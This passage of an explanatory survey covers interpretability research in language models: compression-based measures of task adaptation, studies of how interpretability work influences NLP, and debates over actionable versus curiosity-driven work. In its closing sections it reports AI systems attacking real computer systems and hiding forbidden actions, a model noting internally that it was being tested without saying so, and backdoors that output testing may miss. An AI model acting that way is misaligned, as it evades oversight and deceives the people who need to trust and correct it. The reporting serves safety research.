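To compress the text, they used the language model's own predictions, so text that the model finds predictable takes up fewer bits. They tested the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo3 on three tasks:

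- school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, scored by the share of correct answers
- English-to-French translation, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation
- instruction following on IFEval, which checks rules such as writing only in lower case

Without adaptation, the pre-trained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. For translation, 3,992 bits raised the BLEU score of the 7-billion-parameter model from 22.63 to 34.43. The script in the prompting methods takes 3,704 bits, so programs this short are mostly code. Instruction following required longer programs, with the best scores at a little over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes), still far less than the many terabytes of text used in pre-training.

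A short program can still take a lot of work to find, because its length does not include that work. A small set of LoRA weights may come from training on hundreds of thousands of examples, but only the finished weights add to the program's length.

### Before and after post-training

In post-training, developers teach a pre-trained model to follow instructions and give better answers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared randomly initialised, pre-trained and post-trained versions of the two smaller models to see what each stage contributes.

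Pre-training made high scores possible. With random weights, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 scored at most 1.1% in maths, compared with 67.6% after pre-training. The pre-trained model needed about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) to reach its best score in maths and 25 million bits (3 megabytes) in instruction following. SmolLM3's maths score levelled off only at 50 billion bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes.

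Post-training raised the scores further, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on maths, and made them far easier to reach, with almost no improvement from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. The paper's conclusion gives the length needed after post-training as less than a kilobyte, although 10,000 bits is 1.25 kilobytes.

Part of this drop may have occurred because the post-training data for both models already included training material for the maths and instruction tests. To separate this effect, the researchers also plotted results for translation and for another dataset, e-SNLI, but drew no explicit conclusion from them.

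### Objections and upper bounds

Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues in 2024, and Nathan Lambert in 2025, objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more fine-tuning. They reasoned that if the knowledge were already in the model, a few examples should be enough to reach the maximum score. Vergara-Browne and his co-authors reply that the amount of information needed depends on the target score. A 151-kilobyte program brought the largest Olmo3 model to 78.4% on maths, and their longest programs did not do much better. Getting the remaining answers right may take far more information.

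This answers the objection by narrowing the hypothesis so that the last few points can be hard to gain. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because there is no agreed length at which adaptation stops being superficial.

Runjin Chen and colleagues raised another objection in 2025. They counted knowledge as superficial only if retraining the model's output layer was enough to bring it out, and found that maths needed more than that. But in the new tests, retraining the output layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate, so its failure on maths doesn't rule out a short program of another kind. There is also no obvious reason to count only knowledge that retraining this layer can bring out.

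The researchers also reassessed a 2024 result that seemed to support the hypothesis, in which James Liu and colleagues compressed the changes made by fine-tuning to about one bit per weight. For SmolLM3, that comes to 3 billion bits, while the largest fine-tuning dataset in the new study takes up 30 million bits. Storing the dataset and repeating the training would therefore take about a hundredth as many bits.

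The same reasoning casts doubt on the 6.2-gigabyte figure for SmolLM3, which is roughly the space needed to store all 3 billion weights at 16 bits each. If a program can reproduce those weights by repeating the training on compressed data, it needs only about 4 megabytes. The larger figure would then reflect how the program was written and be a poor measure of how much information the task needs.

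An upper bound can show that a short program exists, which is the kind of evidence that would support the hypothesis, but it can't show that a task requires a long one, because someone may later find a shorter program. The large drop after post-training is a difference between two upper bounds, so its true size is unknown. The researchers tried to shorten their programs by combining stored examples with a few trained weights, but saw no clear improvement. They could not tell whether their estimates were already close to the minimum or the new method was not good enough.

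They also couldn't estimate how long a program would have to be without any language model, so the first half of the hypothesis, that the tasks are complex to begin with, remains a plausible assumption. They suggest judging the risk of publishing a model's weights by how much the weights shorten a program for a harmful task, but that calculation also requires the missing estimate.

### Images and hidden reasoning

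Two other papers from 2026 examine how models process inputs other than ordinary words. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) studies language models adapted to process images. Benno Krojer led the work, and Mosbach, Reddy and Desmond Elliott shared the senior role. The method compares the representation of a small part of an image with stored representations of words in the context of a sentence. Across 15 models, it found a meaningful description for 68% of the image parts, as judged by GPT-5. The older logit lens, which converts a layer's output directly into word predictions, did so for 24%.

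The adapter study used the logit lens to trace languages through the layers, so it may have missed some of what the earlier layers contained. Alabi and his co-authors acknowledged that the method is approximate, but pointed out that the new language was also rare in the middle-to-upper layers, where the logit lens is more reliable.

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested whether models that reason in lists of numbers instead of written words keep several possible answers open at once, as they could in theory. They found signs of this only in small models trained from scratch to reason this way. Pre-trained models that they fine-tuned for it used a shortcut, and removing the hidden reasoning steps lowered their accuracy by at most one percentage point.

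### Current directions

Bibliographic listings credit Mosbach as a co-author of two papers from May 2026. One, *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, again addresses the problem of adding languages to a model trained mostly on English. It uses OLMoE, a model with 64 small networks, or experts, in each layer. A router chooses eight of them for each word piece, and the researchers analyse these choices to find a more efficient way to adapt the model.

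*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) proposes a way to predict how well a model will do on a task before anyone runs the full test. Developers often look at a model's loss on general text, which is a poor guide to how well it reasons. The proposed measures instead track how the model predicts each next word piece in an expert's written solution. When the researchers ranked different models on reasoning tests, the best of these measures had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.36 for loss. They also used such measures to forecast a model's later performance from early stages of its training.

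## Whether interpretability research has practical impact, 2024 to 2026

The BERT stability study produced a recipe that other researchers could use. Critics of interpretability and analysis (IA) research say it produces too few such recipes to affect how developers design and build new models.

The criticism became more pressing as the field grew. At ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, the number of IA papers rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any subject track that had existed since 2020. In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues tried to measure how much this work had influenced the rest of NLP. They defined IA broadly to include studies of training and of models' weaknesses as well as work on models' internals.

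### Counting citations

Mosbach and his co-authors started with all the papers that ACL and EMNLP published from 2018 to 2023, including 477 on interpretability and analysis (IA). Using data from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, they added every paper that cited these or was cited by them. The resulting citation graph contains 185,384 papers. Semantic Scholar also labels the purpose of each citation (background, methods or comparing results) and whether the cited paper was "highly influential" on the one citing it.

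The two conferences assign their own papers to tracks, but most papers in the graph came from elsewhere, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict a paper's track from its title and abstract. Its F1 score, which reflects both how many of its labels were right and how many of the true cases it found, was only 0.61 out of 1. They note that many papers could fit several tracks. When they tested how well the classifier recognised IA papers in two other sets, its accuracy was 78.1% and 87.8%. They also checked their findings using only papers whose track they knew.

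A few famous papers can account for most of a field's citations, so comparing totals would be misleading. Mosbach and his co-authors used the Citation Success Index instead:

CSI(A, B) = P(citations of a > citations of b)

Here a and b are papers drawn at random from fields A and B in the same year. For 2023, the index for IA against machine translation was 57.1%, so a random IA paper had more citations than a random machine-translation paper about four times in seven. This lead was modest, but only the ethics and large language model tracks had an advantage over IA that year.

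Most citations to IA papers came from outside the field, although the same is true of other tracks. This result also depends on the classifier, because any citing IA paper it failed to recognise would be counted as outside the field. IA papers were unusually central to the citation graph. The researchers measured how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others, and the median IA paper ranked second, behind the median paper on large language models.

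### What other researchers took from the field

To find out what the citations were for, two of the authors sorted 585 papers by theme, based on their titles and abstracts:

- 29 papers that more than one survey respondent named as an influence
- the 50 most-cited IA papers
- the 50 most-cited papers outside IA
- 456 papers outside IA that at least one of the ten most-cited IA papers had highly influenced

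The abstract gives the total as 556, apparently because it leaves out the 29 papers from the survey.

Over a third of the 456 papers proposed new methods. Some proposed methods for in-context learning that drew on an analysis of the role of the examples in a prompt. Others proposed methods for reducing bias and cited datasets that test models for stereotypes. Mosbach and his co-authors present these as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability and analysis work does not lead to better models.

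How far these examples answer the critics depends on the definition of interpretability and analysis (IA) research. A dataset that tests for stereotypes shows how a model behaves but not how it works internally, so someone who doubts the value of studying a model's internals could accept these examples without changing their mind.

The results for the 50 most-cited papers outside IA were less favourable. IA work had highly influenced 22 of them. The researchers conclude that the most influential work in NLP acknowledges IA findings but is probably not driven by them. However, some of these papers had little IA work to draw on. HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, dates from 2018, two years before the conferences introduced their IA tracks.

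### What researchers said

Between March and June 2024, 138 people answered the researchers' survey, 61% of whom did not work on IA. Of all the respondents, 133 considered IA work important, and only nine said it did not affect their own work. The others described its influence in several ways:

| Influence of IA research | Respondents who work on IA | Respondents who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
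| Changes their view of what models can and cannot do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Most respondents thought that without IA findings, NLP would still have progressed over the previous five years, but more slowly. People who worked on IA, read a lot of it or often used its concepts all rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. They may have had a more accurate picture, as Mosbach and his co-authors suggest, or they may have been judging the average paper while outsiders knew only the best ones.

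Opinions also depended on the subject. Among respondents, 72% said IA was "very important" for work on bias, and 63% said the same for work on reasoning. But 31% said it was not important for engineering large language models, the use that most concerns the critics.

A quarter of the survey answers about what the field lacked mentioned a unified, big-picture understanding. The next most common complaints were that the work was not useful in practice, did not improve models and did not lead to action. Another 10% said researchers had not agreed on reliable methods. Mosbach and his co-authors therefore recommended that IA researchers think more about the big picture, do more actionable work, put people at the centre of their research and develop standard, robust methods.

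### From citations to impact

The study provides good evidence that researchers outside IA read and use IA findings, but weaker evidence of practical impact. People cite papers for many reasons, as Mosbach and his co-authors acknowledge, and not always with approval. They found that researchers cited influential IA papers mostly as background but tended to cite highly cited papers from other fields for their methods.

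The survey reached few practitioners. PhD students made up 41.3% of the respondents, and only one respondent worked in industry without being a researcher. The sample of papers also left out machine-learning conferences and the blogs where much work on models' internal mechanisms appears. Including these could have made the field look more or less useful.

One respondent objected that the survey measured value in absolute terms. Even if IA research helps, the same people might have achieved more by working on something else. The researchers reply that their citation analysis adds a relative view, and that the best use of resources is a matter of opinion. But neither the citation analysis nor the survey answers the objection. The Citation Success Index compares papers' citation counts, not how much good they do for the effort involved. The survey question about slower progress comes closer,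 but respondents had to imagine NLP without IA findings, not what IA researchers might have done instead.

### Workshops on actionable interpretability

Mosbach and Geva returned to the call for more actionable work by helping to organise a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, name seven organisers: Tal Haklay, Hadas Orgad, Anja Reusch, Mosbach, Sarah Wiegreffe, Ian Tenney and Geva. COLM (2026), a conference on language models, listed the same seven as organisers of a second workshop, scheduled for 9 October 2026 in San Francisco.

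The ICML call for papers invited comparisons between interpretability methods and alternatives such as fine-tuning and prompting, as well as applications in areas such as healthcare, finance and cybersecurity. The ICML programme on 19 July 2025 included a talk by Byron Wallace, "What (if anything) can interpretability do for healthcare?", and one by Emma Bortz, "Actionable Interpretability with NDIF and NNsight", about software for studying the internals of openly available models.

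An attendee's account of the workshop, *is interpretability for control or for science*, describes a question to the panel about how to interest other fields, given that researchers in those fields often consider interpretability "not that useful". Although the workshop was about the usefulness of interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who thought the work was not actionable enough.

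### A standard for usefulness

In May 2026, Orgad led a position paper that drew partly on discussions at the workshop. Mosbach is one of nine co-authors credited with equal contributions after Orgad, and Geva is the last author. Eleven of the twelve authors had organised the workshop, given an invited talk or sat on its panel, so the paper comes from people who already supported the idea.

Orgad and colleagues argue that the field's main problem is the lack of a way to judge success, rather than a lack of new methods. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that inform or guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. An action here is a decision that someone would not have made without the insight. This is a stricter test than citation, because even a paper that Semantic Scholar labels "highly influential" may not have changed what its readers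 did.

The paper describes actionability as a matter of degree along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify an action, from a vague remark that a finding could help safety research to full instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works, from an untested idea to a systematic evaluation with results that matter outside the field.

Geva's own work shows how a finding can become more actionable over time. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that some layers of a language model work like a memory, where a pattern in the text retrieves the information stored with it. They recommended no specific action, so Orgad and colleagues rate the work low on both dimensions. A year later, Kevin Meng and colleagues used this view of the layers to develop a method for changing individual facts in a model, which Orgad and colleagues rate high on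 both.

The authors also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives, not only with each other. For example, someone who uses a sparse autoencoder to make a model refuse harmful requests should compare it with a well-written prompt and with a small set of LoRA weights. The method's value is whatever it adds to these simpler ones. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, showed that prompting and fine-tuning often control a model's output better than interpretability methods do.

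According to the paper, researchers should not only show an improvement on one test but also check whether the finding holds for other models and random seeds, and whether changing one behaviour leaves the model's other abilities intact. When an explanation is meant to help a person decide something, such as a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, researchers need to test whether it improves that decision.

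Orgad and colleagues point to successes, including the Mamba model, whose design drew on research into how language models learn from their prompts. They acknowledge that such cases are a small part of the literature. They attribute this partly to incentives, since a paper can be accepted for a new method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering".

They also cite the 2024 study, but describe its findings more negatively than Mosbach and colleagues did. According to the position paper, the study showed that the field's influence is mostly conceptual and that most citations do not credit changes to training, architecture or evaluation. Mosbach and colleagues did find that background citations were the most common. But they emphasised the new methods that built on IA work, and their citation labels did not record whether a paper had led to a change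 in training or architecture.

### The claim about alignment

The position paper's boldest claim is that alignment, in the broad sense of making AI systems behave as people intend, "cannot be fully established without interpretability" because it depends on what a model is optimising for. Orgad and colleagues doubt that anyone can rule out a capacity for deception without understanding how a model makes decisions, or find every hidden backdoor by testing only its outputs.

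This doubt is reasonable because testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and a backdoor may respond to one they never try. The argument supports the need for something beyond testing, but it does not show that interpretability can provide it. According to the paper itself, proving the absence of dangerous mechanisms is largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

There is better evidence for the more modest claim that interpretability can reveal things a model's outputs do not. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe internal representations in words and another to reconstruct them from the descriptions. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model represented internally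 that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

The method also comes close to the standard that Orgad and colleagues propose. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents that could use the method did better than the baselines. But the training does not directly reward accurate explanations, so the researchers checked their findings from the audit with other methods.

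Mosbach's public views on interpretability, safety and governance come from joint papers, and all twelve authors made the claim about alignment. He was also one of five moderators of a round table on the subject at the INTERPLAY workshop on 10 October 2025.

### Curiosity and safety

Some researchers think usefulness is the wrong standard. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the study of AI models to Galileo pointing a telescope at the sky, which had no practical purpose at the time. David Bau, who studies the internals of language models, argues that AI gives people a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart. It could help turn old philosophical questions about thought, belief and meaning into scientific ones.

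Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't disagree. They think the field will have more impact if it keeps track of actionability, but they do not require every project to be useful straight away. In their summary, Bau argues that nobody can yet tell which techniques will turn out to be useful. What Bau wrote was broader, that people should pursue these questions even if there is no practical reason to answer them.

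The reply therefore treats curiosity as a long-term investment rather than an end in itself. Several respondents to the 2024 survey had also valued IA research for its own sake, and one said, "It's cool! That's enough for me." Geva's memory paper would have scored badly if reviewers had made actionability a core criterion in 2021, yet it led to one of the position paper's own success stories. Orgad and colleagues call such exploratory work essential but do not explain how reviewers should weigh it against work with immediate uses.

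Other researchers agree that interpretability should be useful, but think safety is the only use that counts. Some of them worry that the same insights could help developers build more powerful and therefore more dangerous models. Orgad and colleagues respond that interpretability should serve human users more broadly, by making models both safer and better-performing. This explains their wider definition but doesn't answer the worry about more powerful models.

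They cite *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and seven co-authors, as one example of the safety-only view. It describes how Google DeepMind's team had moved away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that working on measurable tasks also protects researchers from fooling themselves. Orgad and colleagues similarly argue that practical tests provide evidence that a finding reflects how the model really works. Nanda denies that the team now does only applied work, so his position is closer to Bau's than the titles suggest.

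### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had also shifted its focus over the previous year, from a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully towards research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team continues to do some basic research.

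Jack Lindsey attributes the change to Anthropic's own safety needs. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes trouble harder to detect by reading what they write. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Anthropic already bases monitoring on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

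The more ambitious approach still has supporters. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned a 2026 workshop around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious research. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up too early on studying networks directly. Many had concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons after finding, for example, a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes much of this apparent mixing to design problems in an early image model and to weak tools. With later design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that model's last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and extends it to language models with trillions of parameters. If it is right, fully understanding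 a model may be much more achievable than the field's recent changes of direction suggest.
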